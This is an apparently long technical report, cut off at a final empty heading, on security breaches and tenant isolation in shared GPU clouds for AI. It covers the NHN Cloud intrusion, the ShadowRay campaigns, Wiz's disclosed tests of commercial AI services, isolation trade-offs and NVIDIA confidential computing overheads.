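Criminals have broken into machines that run AI workloads several times since 2023. In the cases with a public explanation, they got in through software flaws or through services that operators had left open. Security researchers testing commercial AI services have also reached other customers' data, and they reported what they found to the providers.

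### NHN Cloud

The most serious known intrusion through GPU software happened at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers. Its site in Gwangju has been the country's National AI Data Center since October 2023 and runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026).

NHN Cloud said in a notice on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into containers at Gwangju. It said the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The company also found malware on some hypervisors, and records of some customers' virtual servers on those hypervisors communicating with outside machines.

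NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on 5 December, six days after the first attempt (차, 2026, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*). It told customers the next day and said it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Some English-language coverage still repeats that statement, including *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

That statement is out of date. On 8 December NHN Payco, a digital wallet service in the same corporate group, said that the attack had leaked personal data about roughly 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The leaked data included names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and for some users national identity numbers and ID photos, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). Payco said that it had encrypted the important information and that the attacker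 did not get the decryption keys. Login details, payment passwords and card details did not leak.

The attacker took the data from Payco's servers between 2 and 6 p.m. on 5 December, and Payco noticed at about 4 p.m. the next day, according to 홍 (2026), in *NHN페이코 해킹에 606만명 정보 유출…간편결제 최대 규모*. If the first attempt on 29 November succeeded, the attacker was inside NHN Cloud's systems for more than six days before taking it. Faster detection might have prevented the loss.

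Payco's customers lost data through an attack that began on GPU machines in Gwangju. Payco's servers were in another city, in NHN Cloud's Pangyo region, and the company believes that the intrusion spread there along "a specific path", which it has not described (권 (2026), in *NHN페이코 해킹의 경고…클라우드 뚫리면 고객사도 위험하다*, a report from the Yonhap news agency).

NHN Cloud has not said which driver flaws the attacker used, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were among those NVIDIA fixed in September. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* adds that the company has not disclosed the driver version, the number of customer systems affected, or how the attacker moved from a container to the hypervisors. NHN Cloud's notice mentions the driver but not the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which earlier container escapes exploited.

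The published account leaves at least two things unexplained. The first is how the attacker got onto the machine, since exploiting a driver flaw normally requires already being able to run a program there. They may have rented capacity like any other customer or used a second flaw. The second is how the attacker got from Gwangju to Pangyo, which a driver flaw can't explain.

ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud responded by disabling the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoking access rights that it believed had leaked. The attacker may therefore have reached the hypervisors and the second region through the provider's own management system, without needing a flaw in the hypervisor. If so, stricter separation of the management systems might have protected Payco even with the driver unpatched.

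Public agencies use NHN Cloud in both regions. Gwangju's local government says that the agencies' part of the cloud has its own network and that it knows of no damage there. 권 points out that the protection from a separate network also depends on whether the agencies share physical servers, virtualisation software or management systems with the part the attacker entered.

Korean newspapers have raised the possibility that the attacker used ARTEX, an AI-based penetration testing tool, but they give no evidence for it. They have also looked for a cause in the company's security budget, which is a poor explanation for the breach. According to 차, NHN Cloud's security spending fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% in 2025. But revenue rose by more than half in that time, so these figures imply that spending stayed at around 6.4 billion won. The percentage was also still higher than at the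 other two large Korean cloud companies.

As of 9 December, NHN Cloud was still investigating how much the attacker took. The company has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea, and more of them may still report losses. None of the published accounts mentions stolen model weights, though Faisal reports that the attack exposed the content of services on the affected customer servers.

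### ShadowRay

The longest-running known campaigns against AI clusters targeted Ray, an open-source program that distributes work across a cluster, and needed no driver flaw. Ray lets users submit a program through a web interface and then runs it on many machines. The interface required no password because Ray's developer, Anyscale, expected operators to keep it on a closed network. If an operator put it on the internet, anyone could submit a program.

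The public catalogue lists this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8. Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, saying Ray was working as designed. Some security scanners ignore disputed entries, so they could miss an exposed cluster.

In March 2024 Oligo, the company that later found the ShadowMQ flaws, reported that attackers had been using these open interfaces for at least seven months. It named the campaign ShadowRay and counted hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers used the clusters' computing time to mine cryptocurrency. They could also take anything stored on the clusters, including database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. For some victims, those credentials were probably worth more than the stolen computing time.

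In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to spread their mining software through each cluster, and used compromised clusters to search for others to infect. They limited the software to about 60% of a machine's processing power to attract less attention, and shut down rival mining software that was already running. They could also use the machines to flood websites with traffic. On one victim's cluster, Oligo found 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets that the attackers could access.

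The attackers kept their malicious code on the code-hosting service GitLab. When GitLab removed it in November 2025, they moved to GitHub within days.

In 2025, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that outsiders could reach over the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Some may have been decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and others may have had protection that a simple scan would miss. The number of clusters that the second campaign took over is unknown.

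### GPUStack and LiteLLM

Attackers have also targeted other software that manages models and GPUs. In November 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in GPUStack (CVE-2026-102895) to its list of flaws that attackers have used. GPUStack is an open-source program for running models across a group of GPU machines. CISA adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, but one intrusion is enough, and the list does not include victims, dates or what the attackers took. The listing is therefore a good reason for operators to patch GPUStack, but it provides almost no evidence of how many clusters attackers have entered.

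Microsoft has described intrusions involving LiteLLM, the gateway in which Wiz found flaws with an AI agent's help. Attackers can also steal computing time by copying the keys stored in a gateway, which let them send requests from anywhere that are billed to the owner. The model provider sees only unusually high usage by a valid customer.

### Wiz's tests of live services

Wiz's researchers have shown how far an ordinary customer could break into three commercial AI services. They reported each problem to the provider before publishing it, and the providers fixed them all.

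Researchers at Wiz uploaded a pickle-format model containing their own code to Hugging Face, which runs models that its users upload. The service loaded the model and ran the code in a container. From there, the researchers could get the host's credentials, because the cloud's internal credential service also answered requests from containers. Those credentials gave them enough access to the shared Kubernetes cluster to put other customers' models at risk.

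Wiz found a second route of attack, through the Hugging Face service that hosts small applications. Customers' container images were kept in a shared store whose permissions were too broad, so one customer could have overwritten another's image. Hugging Face fixed both problems before Wiz published them in April 2024, and adopted Wiz's commercial scanning product to look for similar ones. It continues to accept pickle files, which many users depend on, and scans them for suspicious content.

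Replicate also runs models that customers supply, packaged as containers. Wiz uploaded a malicious model and found that its container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own containers, which was already logged in to a queue holding many customers' requests. By inserting commands into the open connection, Wiz could have read other customers' prompts or changed the answers they received, without learning the queue's password. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. Replicate fixed it and said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited it.

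SAP's AI Core, a service on which companies train and run models with their business data, took longer to repair. Wiz ran a normal training job and got around the network restrictions on its container. Inside the network, it found several services that did not require a login. One was shared storage containing customers' code and training data. Another was an old tool for installing software on Kubernetes, which the researchers could use to become administrators of the cluster. They could also get customers' keys for their accounts at Amazon, Microsoft and SAP, so an attacker could have moved from the AI service into the rest of a customer's systems.

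Wiz reported these flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP released a first fix in February, but Wiz bypassed it within two weeks. SAP finished the repairs in May. It said nobody had compromised customer data.

In all three tests, the researchers started with code that the service let them run, then used credentials or internal services that trusted anything inside the network. They didn't attack a GPU in any of the tests. Nanos and colleagues found similar weaknesses at GPU rental companies two years later. The tests are much stronger evidence about commercial services than a laboratory attack on a single card, because Wiz tested the services with their real defences in place. They show what an attacker could have reached, but not that a criminal had found the same routes.

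### Attacks on hardware

No publicly known intrusion has used Rowhammer on a GPU or a hardware side channel between tenants on an accelerator. The known intruders had little reason to try. Learning the length of a neighbour's prompts doesn't help someone mine cryptocurrency, and an open Ray server gives them a whole cluster in one step. A Rowhammer attacker needs a vulnerable card, time to find a weak cell, and a way onto the right machine. In the laboratory, researchers could choose the card and often knew exactly what the victim was running.

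These obstacles probably make hardware attacks rare among ordinary criminals. But a spy who wants one particular company's data and can't find an open port would have good reason to accept the extra work, and would avoid drawing attention to the attack.

A successful side-channel attack might also leave nothing for the victim to find. The attacker runs and times their own programs on rented capacity, without logging in to the victim's account, copying a file or installing anything on the victim's machine. A customer who times a model's replies to detect shared cached text sends only valid requests. The provider could look for odd patterns of use, but the victim's own logs would look normal.

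Rowhammer can leave traces that are easy to mistake for something else. An operator whose GPU crashes after a double flip will probably suspect a faulty card, and the card in the GPUThor tests logged the triple flip as a repair. With ECC off, the memory doesn't report flips. If the attacker then takes over the host, investigators may find the malware without learning how it got there.

A confirmed GPUThor attack could be missing from CISA's public list of exploited flaws, which many operators use to decide what to patch first. The list includes only flaws with a CVE number, and OSG noted in August 2026 that GPUThor had none.

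The first ShadowRay campaign ran for months before Oligo described it, even though the attackers were running mining software on other people's machines. A tenant who only measured delays would leave far fewer traces and be much harder to find, so the absence of reports does little to rule out timing attacks.

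## Which isolation measures stop which attacks, and at what cost?

The intruders at NHN Cloud and on the Ray clusters got well beyond the first machine they entered. Isolation measures give customers separate hardware, operating systems or networks, which limits how far an attacker can go. Each measure blocks only some attacks, and the measures that separate customers most thoroughly tend to leave the most hardware idle.

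### A host or a GPU for each customer

If a customer has a whole host, breaking out of a container only gives them access to a machine they already rent. The provider still has to protect the systems that all its customers share, and clear the machine before the next customer uses it.

Giving each customer a whole GPU on a shared host protects less than giving each a dedicated host, because the customers' containers may still share a driver. They may also share the links between GPUs, unless the provider partitions the NVLink network, as Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* describes.

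The main cost of isolation is idle hardware, because few customers keep a GPU busy. *MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) measured GPU use between 18% and 62% for three training jobs run on eight GPUs.

### Virtual machines around containers

A provider can run each customer's containers in a virtual machine that directly controls a GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, which describes an experimental feature, explains that the host's driver gives up the GPU and the software in the virtual machine operates it instead. An attacker who exploits the driver or the Container Toolkit must still get past the hypervisor to reach other customers.

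Kata Containers, an open-source project, does this automatically by starting a small virtual machine with its own kernel for each workload. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers*, the host must have its IOMMU enabled and no NVIDIA driver installed, and all its GPUs must go to one virtual machine. A customer who needs only one GPU on an eight-GPU host would therefore leave seven idle. The design may not require this restriction, since Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* lists one GPU per workload as a supported arrangement for encrypted execution.

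Virtual machines are also somewhat slower. Bitchebe and Balmau compared a server with a virtual machine that had the same number of processors and amount of memory. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine, and 37% longer for an image-analysis job on eight GPUs. That job prepares a lot of data on the CPU, where virtualisation causes the slowdown. A language-model server does less of this work and would probably slow down less, but the tests didn't include one, and the GPUs were old V100s.

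### Sandboxes that filter calls to the driver

gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, costs less hardware because containers can keep sharing a host. It can answer most kernel calls itself, but GPU programs need the real driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that the sandbox keeps a list of permitted driver calls, forwards those to the host and blocks the rest.

The gVisor sandbox prevents an attacker from reaching driver flaws in functions it blocks, but it passes malicious calls to permitted functions on to the driver with little checking. Its developers say it is much less effective against driver flaws than against kernel flaws. It also supports only certain driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for it to support a driver with an urgent fix.

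Containers in gVisor can still share data outside the GPU. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), which studies leaks through the host's cache of recently read files, points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily give each container its own copy of a file stored on the host.

gVisor's developers call the slowdown for GPU work "negligible" but give no measurements. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files 20% to 40% slower. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for the model to respond, so users would hardly notice. Loading a large model from disk could take noticeably longer.

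### MIG and the IOMMU

MIG instances still share the driver and a few parts of the GPU, including the GH200's access counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that a program in one instance could use up these counters by reading from about 380 blocks of the host's memory.

*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* measured the overhead of MIG on an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the chip into seven instances gives each one 16 of the 132 processing units. This leaves 15% of the units and 17.5 gibibytes (GiB, each slightly larger than a gigabyte) of memory unused.

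Sharing was still worthwhile for most of the programs the team tried. Averaged across the sharing methods, running seven copies at once produced 1.4 times the throughput of running them one after another on the whole chip. Using seven MIG instances cut energy use to 63% of what the one-after-another runs needed. Two programs that already kept the chip busy lost up to 5% of their throughput.

Standard copies between GPU and host memory slowed from about 300 GiB per second to about 40, even on large instances. The team suspects a software bug. The instances also share a power supply. One training job stayed under the chip's 700-watt limit, but seven running together exceeded it, and the chip slowed down.

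The IOMMU adds much less overhead. In tests by Song and colleagues, it added about 116 nanoseconds to each GPU read from host memory. However, it can't stop attacks such as GPUBreach that go through the driver's message areas.

### Separate networks and limited credentials

Network segmentation controls which machines can connect to each other. It keeps outsiders and other customers away from a serving engine's internal ports, but has to let ordinary requests through, so it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Triton. Operators need to restrict outgoing connections too, because the LMDeploy flaw made the engine connect to the attacker.

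Poor network segmentation can expose memory as well as ports. Some clusters let machines read each other's memory directly over the network, without involving the other machine's CPU. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) warn in *CLOAKLM* that another customer could use this feature to reach a model's weights if the provider hasn't divided the network properly.

Credentials determine what an intruder can do next. A serving engine might need only a key that reads one model's weights and expires after an hour. An intruder who steals that key can't use it to change the weights, open other customers' storage or return the following week.

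A short lifetime does little to protect the weights that the key gives access to, though, because a 140-gigabyte model downloads in under two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. An intruder who still controls the engine may also be able to request a new key. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than a short lifetime. Both measures take administrators' time but require no extra hardware.

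### Which measure works against which attack

In this table, a measure "stops" an attack if it closes the known routes from one customer to another, assuming the operator sets it up correctly and the measure itself has no flaws. The prefix-cache column covers customers of the same model service, who share an engine regardless of the hardware it runs on.

| Measure | Unsafe serving software | Container escape | Driver flaw | Bit flips | Leftover data | Prefix-cache timing | Contention |
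|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole host | Reduces | Stops | Stops | Stops | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| Whole GPU, shared driver | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Reduces | Stops | Stops | Stops | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| gVisor | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
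| MIG | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| IOMMU | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Network segmentation | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Limited credentials | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| ECC | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect |
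| Separate prefix caches | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Nobody appears to have tested Rowhammer from a virtual machine with its own GPU, so "Stops" is an inference from how the known attacks work. They take over a host by feeding false data to its driver, but here the driver runs inside the attacker's own virtual machine. The IOMMU also confines the GPU to that virtual machine's memory.

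MIG's effect on Rowhammer is less certain. Its separate memory slices should make it hard to hammer rows next to another customer's data, but a corrupted page table might still point into another slice. Lin and colleagues left MIG out of *GPUBreach* because MIG is mainly a feature of cards with HBM.

gVisor only reduces container escapes because it did not prevent the first Container Toolkit attack. A whole host removes the contention inside a server, but its network traffic may still compete with other customers' traffic. The IOMMU gets "no effect" for contention even though it contributes to one leak, the host-memory channel that Song and colleagues found.

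Network segmentation and limited credentials are rated "reduces" because they limit what an attacker can reach after taking over a host, but they don't prevent an escape or a bit flip.

No measure in the table stops attacks on serving software, because an intruder who controls an engine can read everything the engine can. GIFT, Shi and colleagues' tracking system, addresses this problem.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

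An attacker might also copy a model's weights without breaking into the machine that serves it, by tapping the connection between the host and the GPU or copying the GPU's memory from outside. Jain, Go and Mahajan designed CloakLM to defend against these attacks. They assume that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, so CloakLM doesn't address the container escapes and driver flaws in the table.

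A model is easy to rebuild from a raw copy of memory because PyTorch and vLLM store its weights in long, unbroken stretches. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte blocks. The page tables record where each block is, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can also fill the idle connection to the host with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone copying the weights over that connection.

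The team tested CloakLM on L40S data-centre GPUs. They copied the GPU's memory, then tried its unbroken stretches in different orders until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of weights without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. Dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

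The evidence about tapping the connection is weaker. The researchers had no tapping hardware, so they recorded the transfers in software and simulated what an attacker would see. They tested a small image classifier with two possible answers. After CloakLM reordered the classifier's layers, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

CloakLM did not measurably slow the language models' responses. The dummy traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, and each rearrangement of the memory blocks took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can rearrange them once at startup or repeatedly while the model is running, though doing it often reduces speed somewhat.

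The weights are still unencrypted, and someone who knows where each block belongs can put the blocks back in order. A complete copy of the GPU's memory may contain this information, because it includes the page tables. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read it defeats CloakLM, and say that they want to make theft harder, not impossible. GPUBreach gives an attacker control of page tables, so CloakLM would probably do little against it.

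### Two defences for the host's memory

Song and colleagues tested two ways to stop one customer from timing memory reads to detect another's use of the host's memory. Putting the customers on different memory controllers was the more effective of the two. When they shared a controller, the victim's activity added 336 nanoseconds to the attacker's reads, which normally took 845, but on separate controllers it added only 0.3 nanoseconds.

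Putting customers who don't trust each other on separate processors limits how many a server can hold. The team's server had six GPUs but only two processors, each with its own memory. If every customer needed one GPU and none trusted the others, the provider could safely place only two customers there, leaving four GPUs idle. The researchers did not measure the cost of this restriction.

The other defence hides how much memory the victim is using. The victim's program writes regularly to a fixed area of memory, even when it has less data to store. With a 64-megabyte area, an attacker who retrained their classifier against the defence could distinguish light from heavy use with 70% accuracy, down from 96% without the defence. At 256 megabytes, accuracy was 47%, about the same as guessing.

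The extra writes use memory bandwidth, and the team hasn't measured how much they would slow a real model. The writes also don't hide the victim's data transfer rate, which can still affect the attacker's measurements. Separate controllers are therefore better when a provider has room for them.

### What providers say and what outsiders have tested

AWS says that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to the hosts of its current virtual machines or read customers' memory. NCC Group reviewed this design in 2023 and found no gaps, but a design review doesn't show whether someone could break into the running machines. AWS and Microsoft both rent out fractions of a GPU, and Microsoft's smallest virtual GPU is a sixth of an NVIDIA A10.

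Google uses gVisor mainly in its container service, where customers can choose it for containers with GPUs.

CoreWeave, a large specialist GPU cloud, runs customers' workloads on bare metal and isolates them from each other using a network card with its own processor. This avoids the overhead of a hypervisor, but Nanos and colleagues found that such cards trust the host by default, so the isolation depends on how the provider configures them.

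Tests of live services, including those by Wiz and by Nanos and colleagues, have found serious gaps between design and practice. Customers should ask a provider how its system is supposed to work, and also what outsiders have tried to break and when.

Government guidance on model weights concentrates on storage and access. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and foreign partner agencies advised operators to isolate stored weights in a highly restricted part of the network or in dedicated security hardware, and to turn off hardware communication features that a system doesn't need. RAND, a US research institute, recommended the same year that developers keep copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access to the weights. This advice would limit the damage from a stolen credential, but it predates the GPU Rowhammer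 attacks and doesn't establish whether two customers can safely share a chip.

### Choosing between MIG and whole GPUs

Suppose a provider has 100 customers who run their own programs, and each needs at most half of a 96-gigabyte H100. The provider needs 100 chips if it gives each customer a whole GPU, but only 50 if it uses MIG to split each chip into two instances.

One half gets 64 of the chip's 132 processing units and the other gets 60, which is 9% less than a true half. Each has 46.5 GiB of memory. Most customers would probably accept these smaller halves for a lower price.

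Bitchebe and Balmau say an AWS machine with eight A100s costs at least $32.77 an hour, or about $4.10 per GPU. If the provider could rent out the 50 saved GPUs all year at that price, it would earn about $1.8 million more.

It might not manage that, because customers come and go. If one of the two customers on every chip left, the provider would have 25 chips' worth of free capacity but couldn't offer anyone a whole one. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* explains that an administrator can rearrange an instance only while it is idle. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) found that scattered free space makes shared clusters significantly less efficient at placing new work, and that smarter placement lets them accept more of it.

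The greater problem is that customers who use MIG through containers share a driver. Instead, the provider could give each customer a virtual GPU on top of MIG, but customers would then share NVIDIA's virtual GPU manager, which had a flaw with a severity of 9.9 in September 2026.

Providers should give strangers who run their own code whole GPUs in separate virtual machines, and charge enough to cover the idle capacity. Customers who find that too expensive could rent an entire smaller GPU, such as an L40S with 46 gigabytes of memory.

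MIG is a good choice when both halves of a chip go to the same company. It also suits a provider that runs the models itself and only lets customers send requests, because those customers can't run the programs that driver exploits and contention attacks require. An intruder who broke into one of the engines could run such programs, so the provider would still need to patch the driver promptly.

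## Can hardware encryption protect data from the provider and its other customers?

Giving each customer a separate machine keeps customers apart, but the provider's administrators can still read what runs on it. Confidential computing aims to prevent that by keeping data in a trusted execution environment, and it lets the customer check what is running there before sending any secrets. It should also stop another customer who has broken into the host from reading the data, because that attacker gains only an administrator's powers.

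CPUs had this feature before GPUs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation has it too.

### From start-up to the first request

The provider first switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, which clears its memory. As the GPU restarts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also blocks the host from most of its control settings and from a protected region that covers most of its memory.

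Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested this block on an H100. They read all 4.2 million positions in the address space through which a host normally controls the GPU. In confidential mode, only 1,042 still returned a nonzero value, but NVIDIA has not published what those positions do.

The provider then starts a protected virtual machine and attaches the GPU to it. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

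In the next step, called attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of the software it is running. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine, and the GPU's covers its firmware and settings. Both contain hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. The GPU signs its report with a key derived partly from a secret that NVIDIA put into that particular chip during manufacture.

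The customer's checking software, called a verifier, confirms that the GPU's signature leads back to NVIDIA and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates involved. It then compares the hashes with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The customer also checks the CPU's report using Intel's or AMD's certificates.

The customer should release anything valuable only after both reports pass. For example, a hospital could store a model in encrypted form and wait until then to send the decryption key to the virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

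While the model runs, its data travels between the host and the GPU over PCIe, a connection the provider could tap. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data with one of the shared keys and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its protected region. It sends answers back the same way.

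Each message includes a code that exposes any change to it, and both sides count the messages, so an attacker can't alter a message or resend an old one unnoticed. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the keys and clears the GPU's memory.

A customer who skips the attestation check could unknowingly use a GPU in debugging mode, which leaves its performance counters readable. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its release notes that the driver normally accepts no work until someone has marked the GPU as ready. But a GPU in debugging mode is marked as ready from the start. The attestation check would fail and reveal the debugging mode.

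### What the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the makers of the CPU and GPU, whose keys sign the attestation reports. Much of NVIDIA's firmware and software is closed, so outsiders can't easily confirm that it works as NVIDIA describes.

The customer also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine, because a matching hash proves only that the expected program is running. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) that a report is useful only if the person checking it can interpret what it certifies.

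Confidential computing protects an app's users less than it protects the company that runs the app on a rented virtual machine, because that company chooses the software and could have it record every prompt. The technology keeps the cloud provider from reading the data, but it protects users from the app's company only if their devices also check the attestation reports and somebody has inspected the software.

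### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Both generations encrypt traffic over PCIe, normally by copying it through bounce buffers. Blackwell can also encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, which lets the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly, without the extra copying. This needs a compatible CPU and new system software. Gu and colleagues report that both generations still used bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux gained initial support for the hardware method in February 2026.

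The two generations differ more on NVLink. On Hopper, one virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. A reply in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, calls this "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". To exploit the unencrypted traffic, an attacker would need a rare type of analyser and would probably have to modify the circuit board.

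Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) described this encryption for up to eight GPUs, but when it was published in August 2025, NVIDIA's software supported only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that the encryption worked on servers with eight B200s and driver 590. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across 72 GPUs in the next generation, Vera Rubin.

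It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its HBM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes data in the B200's memory as encrypted. NVIDIA's documentation does not confirm either statement.

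The H100's HBM is not encrypted. NVIDIA's engineers considered it safe from common physical tools because it sits in the same package as the processor. The GPU protects this memory by blocking access to it. An attacker could try to open the package and probe the memory, but Gu and colleagues say this would very likely destroy the chip.

NVIDIA's release notes state that one Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts traffic to its memory chips, which sit outside the GPU's package. The entry for the B200, also a Blackwell GPU, contains no such statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but they are writing about both Hopper and Blackwell, and Hopper's memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA may encrypt memory only where an attacker could reach the wires. Until NVIDIA says otherwise, customers should assume that the B200's HBM is unencrypted.

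| GPU | Host to GPU (PCIe) | GPU to GPU (NVLink) | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted, but access blocked |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | Not confirmed by NVIDIA |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | Encrypted | No NVLink | Encrypted |

In these modes, a virtual machine gets one or more whole GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not support confidential computing on MIG instances, so customers couldn't use MIG to reduce the cost of idle capacity.

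### What a security analysis of the H100 found

Gu and colleagues examined what a malicious host could still learn or change. On a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s, they gave one GPU to a protected virtual machine. They modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record traffic, then inspected the shared memory from the host. This revealed six types of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU.

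Management commands were encrypted, but some of the related control information was not. A malicious host could see when the virtual machine sent commands and might be able to disrupt the order in which the GPU processed them. Some signals that tell the driver a task has finished, including those for clearing memory, also lacked protection.

The team also found a timing leak. They recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that timed them could estimate their size.

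None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But the team could not assess the path that carries customers' data and GPU programs, which matters most to customers, because the NVIDIA software that controls it is closed-source. They saw that it used encryption keys but could only infer how it protected the rest. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may behave differently. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

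### What the protection costs

Once data is in the GPU's memory, the GPU computes on it at normal speed. The slowdown comes mainly from communication with the host and between GPUs.

Chrapek and colleagues rented a machine with one H100 NVL from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in vLLM. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss was smaller with longer prompts and larger batches, because the GPU did more computing for each transfer.

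They also ran the model on Intel CPUs with TDX and no GPU. For small batches, generating the same amount of text cost up to twice as much on the confidential GPU as on the CPUs. The costs were about equal at a batch of 128 requests. A company that runs a small model for a few users may therefore save money by using CPUs with TDX.

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks small. However, each comparison used the same machine and disks with confidential computing on and off, and they published some very poor results.

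The poor results come mostly from how serving engines start GPU programs. The host must send a command for each start, which took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. In a test that imitated a language model generating text, the host started about 181 programs at each step. When it sent a separate command for each program, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as without it. When it recorded the whole sequence and started it with one command, a step took 4% longer in confidential mode.

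With confidential computing turned on, an unmodified version of SGLang on one GPU lost 35% to 39% of its throughput when configured to use separate commands. Recording the command sequence and changing SGLang's code reduced the loss to less than 1%. An operator who doesn't change the code could easily conclude that the hardware is too slow.

The table shows results for systems whose operators had avoided that problem.

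| Hardware | Work | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 NVL | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.4% to 7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 2.8% to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models of about 40 billion parameters | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
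| B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

Encryption slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance for its B300 test, but the 14 results it published average 96.1%.

None of these tests covers a model spread over several servers, where the slowdown could be much larger. Confidential H100 machines could not use the usual fast method of sending data directly between GPUs in different hosts. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measured limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without confidential computing.

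### What encryption does not stop

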